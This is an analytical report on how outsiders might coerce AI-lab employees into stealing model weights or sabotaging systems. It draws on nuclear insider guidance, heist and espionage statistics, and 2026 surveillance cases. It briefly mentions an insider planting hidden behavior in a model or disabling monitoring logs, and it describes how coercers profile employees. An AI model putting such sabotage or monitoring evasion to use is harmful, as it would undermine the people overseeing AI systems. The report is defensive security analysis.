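# Coerced insiders and duress threats against AI lab employees

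## What a coerced insider is and how nuclear security guidance classifies one

A coerced insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's sites, systems or secrets who commits or helps a malicious act because someone threatens them or people they care about. For example, a stranger might call a researcher at an AI company, name the street where her father lives and say he will be harmed unless she copies a certain file by Friday. She may like her job, have no debts and think the theft would be a disaster. But she has a working login, so the caller can get the file through her without breaking in.

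The example is hypothetical. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case like it at an AI developer, so anyone planning for one has to borrow from fields with a longer record, such as nuclear security, banking and counterintelligence. Nuclear security has unusually exact terms for insiders, because governments and plant operators have to write down what kind of insider they fear before they decide what to build against them. Most of these terms carry over to AI companies fairly easily, but they fit coercion least well.

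### What an AI developer has to protect

The file in the example would most likely hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer may spend months and a great deal of money producing them, but anyone who copies them has the model and can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards.

A caller might instead want algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. Some of this knowledge is in code and internal documents, but much of it is in people's heads, and a researcher can pass it on in a conversation that leaves no trace on the company's network. A caller might also want access to the computers that train and serve the company's models, or to the software that monitors them. Someone with the right privileges could spoil a training run, plant hidden behavior in a model, or switch off the logging that would reveal someone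 else's theft.

Employees need access to these assets to do their work, so the locked doors and firewalls that keep strangers out have to let them through. An outsider who lacks the skill or patience to get past the company's defenses may see threatening an employee as easier. The appeal of this approach depends partly on how many people can reach the asset alone. A company where a thousand people can copy the weights offers a coercer many more targets than one where ten can.

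### Insiders in the IAEA's guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology, issues non-binding security guidance to its member states. Its guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G, revised in 2020) defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to nuclear material, associated facilities and activities, or sensitive information who could commit or facilitate a criminal or intentional unauthorized act.

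The word "could" makes this definition broad. It covers trusted employees at every level, as well as vendors, contractors, inspectors and first responders who come in from time to time. An insider who knowingly does something malicious is an "insider adversary". The previous edition, the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008), defined an insider as an adversary with authorized access. The newer usage suits coercion better because the researcher is already an insider before she gets the call, and she becomes an insider adversary only if she starts to copy.

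The IAEA names three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders:

- Access covers physical entry, and also remote access to computer systems and networks.
- Authority is the power to carry out operations or to direct other people.
- Knowledge runs from a rough idea of the layout to an expert understanding of how to get round the protection.

One of the three can be enough. The agency's example is a headquarters manager who seldom enters the facility but can issue a counterfeit delivery order. The equivalent at an AI company might be a manager who has never accessed the weights but can approve someone else's request to download them.

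Insiders can also choose the weakest target and the best moment, and can spread a theft over months in amounts too small to trip a detector. The agency calls this protracted theft, as opposed to abrupt theft in a single act. A coerced insider has less of this freedom because the coercer sets the deadline. A deadline of a few days favors abrupt theft, such as copying the weights once, while a threat that lasts for years could lead to a slow leak of insights.

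The agency then sorts insiders by what they do. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the guide.

| Type | What this insider does | Possible example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Has no malicious intent; an adversary exploits them without their knowledge | Clicks a disguised link and gives away a login |
| Passive | Knowingly supplies information and takes no other part | Describes a training method, or names the colleagues who can reach the weights |
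| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit to carry out the act or help with it | Copies the weights, or disables an alert so that others can |
| Active, violent | Does the same and is also willing to use force against people | Overpowers a guard to let others into a server hall |

The IAEA expects a passive insider to drop out once identification becomes likely. It expects the same of an active, non-violent insider, who it says might risk detection (somebody notices that something is wrong) but probably not identification (somebody knows who did it). The 2008 edition of the guidance already described non-violent active insiders as unwilling to be identified. The IAEA makes no such prediction for violent insiders, and it warns that a non-violent insider may turn violent as circumstances change.

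### The design basis threat

These types matter in practice because they feed into the design basis threat, a written description of the inside and outside adversaries against whom a facility must design and test its protection. State authorities draw it up from intelligence and other credible sources, and the operator must show that its protection would hold against the adversaries described. If the description has a passive insider helping four armed outsiders, the operator must plan for attackers who know the guards' rota. If it includes an active, non-violent insider, the operator must consider what one trusted technician could carry out of the building alone.

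The IAEA recommends the four types for this purpose and for writing the scenarios that evaluators use to test a facility. It also advises states to consider insiders' attributes and motivations when they describe the threat. A state can therefore include a coerced insider in its design basis threat, and some may have done so, but outsiders cannot easily check. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a guide on applying its design basis threat for sabotage that covers active and passive insiders, but the guide contains protected information and the commission does not release it.

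An AI company could write the same sort of document for itself. It would have to decide which insiders to include and would probably start from the published types, so it matters in practice whether those types can include the researcher in the example.

### Is the coerced insider a separate category?

The IAEA's guide sorts insiders into the four types in the table, none of which depends on why the person acts. It lists coercion among the motivations for malicious acts, along with money, ideology, revenge and ego, and notes that an insider may have several of these at once. A coerced employee who opens a door is therefore the same type of insider as a bribed employee who opens it, contrary to the common claim that nuclear guidance puts coerced insiders in a category of their own.

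The 2008 edition had the same structure. The IAEA divided insiders into passive and active, the active into violent and non-violent, and the violent into rational and irrational, and it mentioned coercion as a force that could lie behind any of them. If anything, it explained how coercion works more plainly than in the 2020 edition, noting that an adversary could force someone to become an insider by coercing members of his family. In 2020, the only example of coercion in the IAEA's list of motivations is blackmail. The 2020 guide treats threats to families mostly as something for the employer to prevent, recommending security awareness programs that may reduce the risk of threats to employees and their relatives.

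The claim may owe something to *Insider Threat*, a set of American training slides by Landers, a clinical psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that contains the phrase "internally motivated or externally coerced". People sometimes credit the slides to Sandia National Laboratories instead. The phrase appears on a slide headed "Insider Categories", next to the familiar passive, active, nonviolent and violent. It reads most naturally as a separate distinction, so that a passive or active insider could be either self-motivated or coerced. On the next slide, Landers lists coercion, glossed as "family or self threatened", as a motivation alongside ideology, money, revenge, ego and psychosis. That is close to the IAEA's treatment of coercion, with a little more emphasis.

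A Sandia scheme for classifying insiders includes "coerced" as a category, though it comes from a study of robberies. Nuclear facilities have few public insider cases to learn from, so researchers in the field have looked at casinos, drug companies and thefts of valuables. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) examined 23 large heists and heist attempts, noted how much access each insider had, and gave each one two separate labels. The first is origin, or how the person came to help: planted, recruited, opportunistic, unwitting or coerced. The second is role, which uses the nuclear scheme of passive, active nonviolent and active violent.

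Of the 27 insiders, 11 were coerced, the largest group by origin. The robberies were chosen because they were spectacular, and many of the 11 were threatened on the spot during the robbery, so the figure is not an estimate of how often employees are coerced in general.

The double label is easiest to see on the teaching cards in Sandia National Laboratories' *Heist Insiders* (2016). Two of them cover the 2006 robbery of the Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, England. A cash administrator who filmed the inside of the depot for the thieves is labeled "recruited" and "passive". The depot manager, whose family the thieves abducted and threatened, is labeled "coerced" and "active nonviolent". From the role labels alone, a reader would learn that one man supplied information and the other got the gate opened, but not which of them wanted the robbery to succeed.

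This scheme has reached nuclear specialists. *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* (Camp and Williams) repeats for nuclear readers the finding that coerced, active, nonviolent insiders were the most common inside help in the heists. *The Other Insiders* (Applegate, 2014), slides by an Air Force cadet interning at Sandia, uses the same five origins and raises the possibility that a two-person rule makes coercion more of a problem. Both are research, and neither binds or advises a regulator. Nuclear guidance treats coercion as a motive, though some researchers at a nuclear laboratory have made it a category.

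### Does a coerced insider stop when identification is likely?

There is a reasonable case for the IAEA's approach. An operator has to stop the act whether the employee is frightened or greedy, and protection that can withstand any single active insider does so whatever the motive. Several of the measures the IAEA recommends work this way, notably dividing access, authority and knowledge so that one insider is unlikely to have enough of them to complete a malicious act.

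The agency also predicts how each type of insider will behave, but how people behave under the risk of discovery depends on their reasons. Consider first a willing insider who expects to gain G, whose employer has a probability p of identifying him, and who would lose C in prison time, career and reputation if identified. If he weighs these, he goes ahead only when G is larger than p × C. Cameras, badge records and access logs raise p. Few bribes are worth a long prison sentence, so raising p far enough will stop most willing insiders, and the IAEA's prediction looks sound for them.

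The researcher's calculation replaces G with H multiplied by q, where H is the harm threatened against her father and q is the chance that the caller would carry it out if she refused. Few people would put any C above the death of a parent or child, so she may go ahead even when p is 1 and she is certain that her employer will identify her. A lower q would change this, for instance if she had good reason to think that the police could get to her father first, but more cameras would not.

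A coerced insider will probably still be secretive, because the caller has told her to talk to nobody and an alarm partway through might stop the copying and lead the caller to carry out the threat. She could look exactly like the non-violent insider in the guide until a colleague recognizes her and she carries on regardless. A facility that tests itself with role-players who give up when recognized could therefore pass the test and still fail to stop her.

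The IAEA's assumption holds up better for blackmail. When a coercer threatens to expose a secret, the victim complies to avoid exposure, and being identified by the employer tends to expose the secret too. A man who leaks documents to hide an affair has a strong reason to stop once he is sure that investigators will go through his private life. Blackmail, the one example of coercion that the IAEA gives beside its list of motives, is therefore the kind that weakens its predictions least. Threats of violence against relatives weaken them most, and the 2008 edition's mention of family members referred to such threats.

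How much she has to do also matters. If the caller only wants her to explain a technique, she is a passive insider, and a conversation outside work carries little risk of identification, so the question of whether she would have stopped doesn't arise. That question matters most when the caller wants her to copy weights or tamper with systems, because those actions leave records.

### Would anyone see it coming?

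The warning signs also depend on motive. The IAEA advises employers to look for money troubles, extreme ideology, a desire for revenge, addiction, psychological conditions, severe dissatisfaction with work or private life, and any other factors that would allow someone to coerce the employee. Most of the list describes a person who might come to want to do harm. The researcher in the example would show almost none of these signs. In particular, she should not be disgruntled, because she has no quarrel with her employer.

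Landers describes an insider's attempt as motivation plus opportunity, where opportunity consists of access, knowledge and authority. Screening is meant to reduce motivation. Coercion lets an outsider create motivation at any time in whichever employee has the opportunity, and an interview held the year before could not have detected it. The employer is left with limiting opportunity. Landers doubts that screening can identify individuals even in ordinary cases, because insider crimes are so rare that hardly any test could predict who will commit one. Suppose a company of 2,000 has one coerced employee, and a test catches 90 percent of such people but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 200 innocent employees and probably the coerced one.

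A coerced employee would also show few of the signs that have led investigators to real spies. In the ten espionage cases that Camp and Williams compared, seven of the spies acted at least partly for money, and financial records helped investigators identify two of them, the CIA officers Aldrich Ames and Jim Nicholson. A coerced employee has no new wealth to explain. The Sandia cards list the Securitas manager's compensation as "His Life". Eight of the ten spies also took what they passed on in the course of their normal duties. It would therefore be risky to rely on software that looks for unusual behavior, because it may not flag a researcher opening a file they work with every day.

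Coercion could still show in two ways. First, blackmail relies on a fact about the employee that someone else may know. One of the ten was Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk in Ghana whose motives, according to Camp and Williams, were seduction and blackmail. Someone could have reported her relationship with a foreign national, but nobody did in time. Second, the employee may show strain. Landers explains odd behavior at work as a response to chronic distress, which sets in when a person's stressors exceed resources such as money, friends and emotional stability. Family concerns head his list of common stressors. An employee under threat for months might well become withdrawn or erratic, and a colleague might ask why. If a gang seized the employee's family only the night before, chronic distress would not have had time to develop. Distress also looks much the same whether the cause is a kidnapper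 or a divorce, so it is a better reason to offer help than to open an investigation.

### A person who may want to be caught

A coerced insider seems harder to deter and to spot than a willing one, but does not want the theft to succeed. Lafleur and colleagues found their result both troubling and promising for this reason, because in coerced insiders "the will to subvert the security system never existed". They argued that designers might substantially reduce the insider problem by giving such people a way out. One robbery they studied, at a Chase Manhattan bank, failed because a manager under threat phoned a disguised message to another manager, who alerted the police.

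A coerced insider may hope that somebody stops her, provided it happens before the weights leave the building and the coercer does not blame her. If she is identified only afterward, she is punished and the coercer still has the weights. If an automatic limit blocks the copy, she can truthfully tell the coercer that she tried, but if a guard turns up because she looked nervous, the coercer may conclude that she talked. She might therefore welcome a control that works on everyone and that she plainly could not have influenced, and dread one that seems to depend on her. She would not necessarily seek out either kind, and if the coercer were holding a relative, many people would do exactly as instructed and hope for the best.

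The evidence for this hopeful side is thin. The phone call at Chase Manhattan is a single incident, and the managers faced robbers in the building rather than a remote caller setting a deadline. Camp and Williams also studied Boris Morros, a Hollywood producer who spied for the Soviet Union under a mixture of blackmail and payment. He later served the FBI as a double agent for about six years, which suggests that people recruited through coercion can change sides. But he had already been a Soviet agent for some thirteen years before that, and there is no sign in their account that anyone had reported him to the American authorities.

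## How an outsider selects, profiles and threatens an employee

Coercing an employee usually takes preparation. An outsider has to choose someone with useful access, learn about that person's life, and find something they can threaten to harm, withhold or expose. The outsider then makes a demand, and perhaps another later. The order can vary. For example, a state that already has power over an employee's parents may start with that power and only then find out what the employee can access at work.

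The employee and the employer can notice different signs at each stage. Unfortunately, they have the least to go on in the early stages, before the employee has done anything for the coercer.

### The charges against Igor D'iu

The best public view of the early stages comes from the case of Igor D'iu, a Russian national whose indictment the US Justice Department announced on November 18, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of spying on the staff of a Silicon Valley technology and defense firm, which they have not named. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it was Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Palantir sells software to businesses and armed forces, including Ukraine's, and is not one of the companies training the leading AI models.

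Prosecutors allege that contacts on Telegram recruited D'iu, helped him cross the border from Mexico in July, and gave him money, equipment and instructions. When he asked who he was working for, they told him "the Motherland". CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* has the fullest account of what he allegedly did next. He went to a coffee shop near the company's Palo Alto office, where he had been told to photograph employees' laptop screens, and he searched online for workers' home addresses, including a senior executive's. On September 3 he followed a female employee's car for nearly 30 miles. She tried to lose him and then called 911.

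FBI agents later found about $18,000 in cash, a forged US passport and a notebook with ten addresses. The Straits Times reports that at least five matched employees' homes, while CBS News describes all ten as employees' addresses. The agents also found profiles of three employees. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff*, the profiles covered the employees' relatives, education, work history, and perceived strengths and weaknesses.

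No court has tested these allegations. In *Criminal Complaint*, Wong (2026), the FBI special agent whose sworn statement supported the arrest, wrote that he had included only the facts he thought necessary to establish probable cause, so the public record is incomplete as well as one-sided. Published accounts of the case describe no threat to an employee and no demand on one. The case can therefore illustrate the first two stages, but anything about leverage or a demand is conjecture.

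### Choosing a person with useful access

If the allegations are right, D'iu's handlers started from a place near the office. Someone sitting in a coffee shop may be able to tell who works for a company, but will find it harder to tell what each employee can access. How much this limits an outsider depends on the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many of its projects. At a company like that, almost any engineer would be a useful target. OpenAI has since started to tighten its internal systems, and in August one of its executives moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work.

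Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). This separation reduces the number of people worth threatening, but it puts more of the risk on those with access and makes them easier for an observer to identify.

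An employee might notice a stranger photographing a screen or asking who works on what. In training sessions, OpenAI tells staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transit, and to wipe down whiteboards, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The first two precautions make employees harder to pick out in public. The company also describes a scenario in which a spy, who always turns up at a playground with a child, makes small talk with a parent who works at OpenAI and keeps asking about work.

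Employers see little of what happens in a coffee shop or a playground, but they have a better chance of noticing someone inside the company who is gathering names, because questions put to an internal tool leave a record they can check, unlike an outsider's web searches. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports from a court filing that he also used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, and that a Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. His attorney called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the charge concerns recording, not stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Nobody has reported that he was threatened.

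### Learning about the person's life

Employees can't see much of the research done on them at this stage. D'iu allegedly looked up employees' addresses in August, and the published accounts don't suggest that any employee knew. The first sign that anyone is known to have acted on was a car that followed one of them in September.

The Straits Times reports that D'iu followed two employees on consecutive days. Either incident alone might look like a bad driver or an unwelcome admirer. According to IBTimes UK, D'iu told police that he followed the woman because he found her attractive and wanted to ask her out. Two incidents involving the same office in the same week would be much harder to dismiss, but only if both employees report being followed and the same person at the company sees both reports. A security team could make this more likely by asking staff to report minor oddities near home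 or on the way to work, even if they aren't sure.

After police contacted D'iu, he allegedly changed cars and phone number, left for Nevada on his handlers' instructions, and later returned to continue the surveillance. The FBI arrested him on October 30, eight weeks after the 911 call. An employee who reports being followed may need help for some time afterward, even if police have spoken to the suspect.

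### Finding a lever

A notebook that lists someone's relatives and weaknesses may have been compiled to prepare a threat, but it could equally have served other plans. A recruiter would want to know a person's work history and strengths before offering money or flattery. Personal details also help someone write a convincing fake message, which would fit the alleged instruction to place a laptop near the company so that his handlers could try to get employees' information remotely.

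Some officials have suggested that the aim was to frighten people. M. Scott Proctor, a senior Justice Department official, called the alleged conduct "an unacceptable attempt at intimidation", as The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026) reports, and the US attorney in San Francisco spoke of an operation to "target and harass" employees. That explanation fits the car chase, in which D'iu allegedly ran a red light, better than the rest of the alleged conduct, such as the notebook, which could not frighten people who didn't know it existed.

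The stalking charge does not settle the question, because prosecutors use it for operations with different aims. The Justice Department's *Two Foreign Nationals Indicted for Plot to Silence U.S. Dissident* announced the same charge against Cui Guanghai and John Miller, who allegedly targeted a US resident over his speech. In that case, prosecutors say the stalking was meant to silence him.

D'iu may not have known what the profiles were for, since someone paid to collect addresses doesn't need to be told the next step. An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Russian national accused of spying on employees*, says it was not immediately clear who gave him his tasks, but that the FBI saw the hallmarks of a Russian intelligence service, which often works through proxies.

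Whether anyone notices the profiling depends on what the coercer plans to use as leverage. A coercer who means to threaten a parent or child needs only an address, and the employee is unlikely to notice anything. The employer might notice if the coercer gets the details from its personnel files, which hold emergency contacts and immigration papers and which few people have a reason to browse.

A coercer who wants a secret to use against an employee sometimes has to create one. OpenAI's training covers "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Mint recounts a story from the sessions in which a foreign service sent a blond woman with Champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a redheaded woman when he turned the first away, and then a young man. The repeated approaches gave him plenty of warning. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments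 to companies, told reporters that people spying on AI companies may also be looking for personal secrets to use for blackmail, but he cited no case.

### Which of the 2026 threats could prepare a demand?

AI company staff received many threats in 2026, and most of those that reporters have described seem to be motivated by anger. In July, The Wall Street Journal published details from police records about Anthropic and OpenAI. The table sorts those incidents, along with the D'iu and Alfozan cases, by what the person behind each one seems to have wanted.

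| Incident | Apparent purpose | Could it prepare a demand on an employee? |
|---|---|---|
| April 10: a Texas man allegedly threw an incendiary at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Officers found a manifesto that called for killing AI CEOs and investors. | To punish or kill | No sign of it |
| April 15: a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". | Unclear; he said he needed to warn someone | No sign of it |
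| April: a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children. | To punish the company for supposedly stealing his work | He picked a lever but asked for nothing |
| June: an Oklahoma man told Anthropic he would come to its office with a pistol. | To get a refund | He made a demand, but not for anyone to misuse their access |
| July to October: D'iu allegedly watched and profiled staff at a defense technology firm. | To collect information, and possibly to frighten | Yes, though other uses are as likely |
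| October: Alfozan allegedly planted a recorder at OpenAI. | To collect information | Possibly, if it had picked up something private |

The Texas man pleaded not guilty. Police arrested no one over the threat to employees' children, and the man who posted it said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone".

A coercer needs the employee to keep their job and access and to stay quiet. Manifestos, public posts and scenes in a lobby make this harder because they bring in the police and alert colleagues. A public threat is therefore weak evidence of coercion, however dangerous the person making it may be. A threat is stronger evidence if it includes something the recipient could do at work to end it. In the police records, only the threat over a refund came with a condition, which a customer service department could have met.

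The Journal also reported that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centers grew sevenfold between late February and May, then declined somewhat in June, according to Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web for threats on behalf of large corporations. Liferaft sells this monitoring. The article gives no starting number, so the rise could be from ten threats to seventy or from a thousand to seven thousand. More importantly, a scan of social media would miss a private message to an engineer. The count may be a fair sign of public hostility, but it provides almost no information about coercion.

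Public hostility could still help a coercer. An engineer who has read about the attack on Altman's house may be quicker to believe a stranger who threatens hers, and a security team sorting through many more angry messages may take longer to find a serious threat. Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process", and that it was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. That process seems useful against people who write repeatedly or show up at the door, but it would do less against someone who avoids notice until making a demand.

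Companies have also concentrated protection on top executives. The Journal cites an analysis by Equilar, a firm that studies corporate filings, which found that 38.1 percent of S&P 500 technology companies disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8 percent in 2021. Palantir's spending rose 150 percent in 2025, to nearly $3 million. An executive may well have the authority to approve a transfer of secrets, but a coercer who wants a file copied would probably have more success targeting an engineer without a bodyguard.

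### The demand

A coercive demand combines a threat with a task, and usually with a deadline and an order to tell nobody. The employee, who may have felt only a vague unease until then, now knows that somebody is coercing her. The employer finds out only if she speaks up or the task itself sets off an alarm.

The closest an AI developer has come to acknowledging this risk is in the registration statement Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. Constantin reports that Anthropic warns there of state-backed actors and competitors who could pressure staff after they join. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* likewise lists outsiders pressuring employees to share sensitive data among the possible insider threats. Model weights give outsiders a reason to apply this pressure. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic calls them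 high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft in the same filing.

The filing is good evidence that Anthropic considers coercion possible, but no evidence that it has happened. Both accounts present pressure on staff as something that could happen, whereas Anthropic states as fact that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Neither account explains what "pressure" covers, and it might mean money, appeals to loyalty or legal orders from a government as easily as threats. Companies about to list their shares also tend to disclose every risk they can think of, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News.

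### Comply or report

A threatened employee can do what the coercer says or tell her employer or the police. A simple model with invented numbers can help illustrate what might sway her choice.

Let H be the harm threatened. Let p_r be the chance that the harm happens after she reports, and p_c the chance that it happens after she complies. Reporting has its own cost R, such as suspicion at work, lost access or weeks of disruption. Complying has a cost L, which includes guilt, the risk of prison and the damage done. She reports if

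p_r × H + R < p_c × H + L.

If H is 100, p_r is 0.3, p_c is 0.1, R is 5 and L is 10, her expected loss is 30 + 5 = 35 from reporting and 10 + 10 = 20 from complying, so she complies. If her employer and the police protect her family well enough to lower p_r to 0.1, and make reporting easy enough to lower R to 1, her expected loss from reporting falls to 10 + 1 = 11. Her expected loss from complying is still 20, so she reports.

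Most of this difference comes from p_r:

| What changes | Cost of reporting | Cost of complying | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 20 | complies |
| Only R, from 5 to 1 | 31 | 20 | complies |
| Only p_r, from 0.3 to 0.1 | 15 | 20 | reports |
| Both | 11 | 20 | reports |

A promise not to punish people who come forward lowers R and is worth making, but in this example it is not enough unless she also has some reason to think her family will be safe. Rewriting the inequality as (p_r − p_c) × H < L − R shows the effect of a graver threat. If H is 1,000 and the other starting values stay the same, she reports only if reporting is less than half a percentage point more dangerous than complying. Harsher penalties for theft hardly help, since raising L from 10 to 50 only brings the cost of complying to 150, against 305 for reporting.

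Blackmail differs because telling her employer exposes the secret, such as an affair or a debt, so p_r is 1. With H at 20 and the other starting values unchanged, her expected loss is 25 if she reports and 12 if she complies. The employer cannot lower p_r, but it can lower H by making clear that people do not lose their jobs over such secrets. If H falls to 2, her expected loss is 7 if she reports and 10.2 if she complies, so she reports. This works only when the main danger of exposure is at work, because an employer cannot promise how a spouse will react.

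The model assumes that the employee knows the probabilities, but she has to guess them, and the coercer is best placed to influence her guess. A caller who says "we will know if you talk" is trying to raise her estimate of p_r, and she may have no way to check it. Her employer could correct the estimate only if it had told her beforehand what it would do for a threatened employee, since she is unlikely to ask once she faces a deadline.

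The inequality doesn't account for panic either. An employee who has just heard someone name her child's school may do the first thing that seems to keep the child safe, without comparing options. The inequality also leaves out the options of stalling, handing over something worthless or quitting.

The model can represent distrust of the employer as a higher R, but that probably understates its effect, because a person who distrusts her company may never consider reporting. According to Constantin, some of the people Anthropic has hired to look for risks among its employees came from US intelligence. An employee might see them as the obvious people to call about a threat, or as the last people she would want to tell. Nationality could matter too. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have described the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security vulnerability,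 and a Chinese researcher who has heard this may expect that reporting a threat would end her career, whatever the company's policy is.

### When the coercer comes back

A coercer can keep making demands after the first one succeeds. Once an employee has copied a file, the coercer can also threaten to reveal what she did, and he may no longer need the original threat. Boris Morros, a Hollywood producer, spied for the Soviet Union for years before he changed sides.

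In the model, an employee who expects repeated demands has more reason to report the first one. Using the first set of numbers, suppose she expects two demands, each with the same 0.1 chance of harm and the same cost L. The chance of harm over both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so complying costs 19 + 20 = 39. Reporting costs 35, so she reports. If she expected only one demand, she would comply. Security training could reasonably warn employees that more demands may follow.

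After she has complied once, the incentive shifts toward complying again, because reporting now also means confessing. Suppose this raises R to 25. Even if her family is well protected, so that p_r is 0.1, her expected loss is 35 if she reports and 20 if she meets the next demand. A company would keep R lower by treating a late report much like an early one, though it could hardly promise that prosecutors would do the same.

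Repeated thefts give the employer more chances to notice. If each theft had a 10 percent chance of attracting attention, independently of the others, ten thefts would have a 65 percent chance of attracting it at least once. The real chance may be far lower for a researcher who passes on only what she handles in her normal work. Aviv Nahum, whose startup sells software for detecting insider risks, told reporters that companies traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do, so they can miss a threat that develops over time. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his description fits a coerced employee well.

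## How often employees are coerced in espionage, bank and cryptocurrency cases

Nobody knows how often outsiders threaten employees into helping them. Researchers have collected cases in which an insider did help, and recorded why. These collections leave out employees who refused and went to the police. The data can therefore show what share of known insiders acted under threat, but not how likely someone is to threaten a given employee this year.

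A few percent of Americans who spied were coerced, compared with about 40 percent of the insiders in the large heists that Lafleur and colleagues studied. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers counted, and the rest probably comes from what the thieves needed the insider to do.

### Americans who spied

The best espionage data come from the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) uses its database to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses, including classic spying, leaks, and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government. It groups them by when they started and identifies the sole or main motive of each.

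| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (2%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. It includes ideological commitments such as communism, so the table has no separate row for ideology. "Ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover, a relative or a handler (the intelligence officer who manages a spy).

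Counting people for whom coercion played any part raises the total from five to 11, or 5 percent. Seven of the 11 started before 1980.

A popular summary of why people spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected in 1979. The list is a fair guide to what a recruiter might try, but it makes coercion look as common as the other motives. In the American data, money alone accounts for about 20 times as many spies as coercion.

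Herbig attributes the decline of coercion to two common threats becoming weaker. Once the Iron Curtain opened, it was harder to threaten people through relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and as Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, the threat to reveal it lost force. Both changes probably mattered, but coercion was already absent as a main motive among the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, and the Berlin Wall did not fall until November 1989. The 1980s also brought a surge of people spying for money, which would have lowered the share of spies who were coerced but not their number. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only five cases to start from.

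The absence of coerced spies in the latest group does not show that foreign intelligence services have given up on threats. Even if the true share were about 4 percent, a sample of 67 would contain no coerced spies about one time in 20. More importantly, 60 percent of the group volunteered, so they were not coerced into starting. Foreign services recruited only about 16 of the 67, and finding no coercion among 16 recruits is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 percent.

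Some firmer evidence suggests that relatives abroad do not usually lead to coerced spying. At least 31 of the 67 had foreign relatives, and coercion was not the main motive of any of them. However, the database covers only American citizens, so Herbig leaves out people like Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national who carried secrets to Beijing for an American spy. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, some of whom have close family under governments that could threaten them, and we can learn little about their risk from the American record.

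### Robberies of banks, depots and vaults

Theft of nuclear material may be a closer comparison, since it also involves a small amount of something very valuable and heavily guarded. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or helped with every such theft whose circumstances are known. This is a strong reason to worry about insiders, but it doesn't show how many of them acted under threat.

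In the heist study, which covers large robberies from 1972 to 2012, 11 of the 27 insiders were coerced. That share overstates how often robbers use the kind of coercion an AI developer would have to plan for.

The team chose famous robberies, which may involve more inside help than ordinary ones. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compiled a larger collection of 121 burglaries, robberies and similar crimes for a 1980 report. About 53 percent of those had a known or suspected insider, compared with about 86 percent in the newer study. All but one of RAND's heists involved less than $30 million in 2012 dollars, while 78 percent of the newer study's involved more. The higher value could explain the extra inside help, which would make the newer study the better guide to thefts of model weights. But comparing the two samples cannot show whether the difference comes from the value of the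 heists or from picking famous cases.

How common coercion appears also depends on whether one counts heists or insiders. Lafleur and colleagues found that fewer heists involved coerced insiders than willing ones, but those that did tended to involve several. If one gang holds three clerks at gunpoint and another bribes a single clerk, coercion accounts for one of the two heists but three of the four insiders.

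Most of the 11 coerced insiders were threatened on the spot. Such threats are a matter for physical security and have little in common with a call that threatens a researcher's father. A closer equivalent is tiger kidnapping, in which criminals hold hostages, often an employee's family, to force the employee to commit a crime at work. Lafleur and colleagues put only two of the 23 heists in this category, the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast and the 2006 Securitas robbery. Together they involved at least three of the 11 insiders.

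| Who is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American spies whose main motive was coercion | 5 of 209 | 2% |
| American spies for whom coercion played any part | 11 of 209 | 5% |
| Heist insiders who were coerced in any way | 11 of 27 | 41% |
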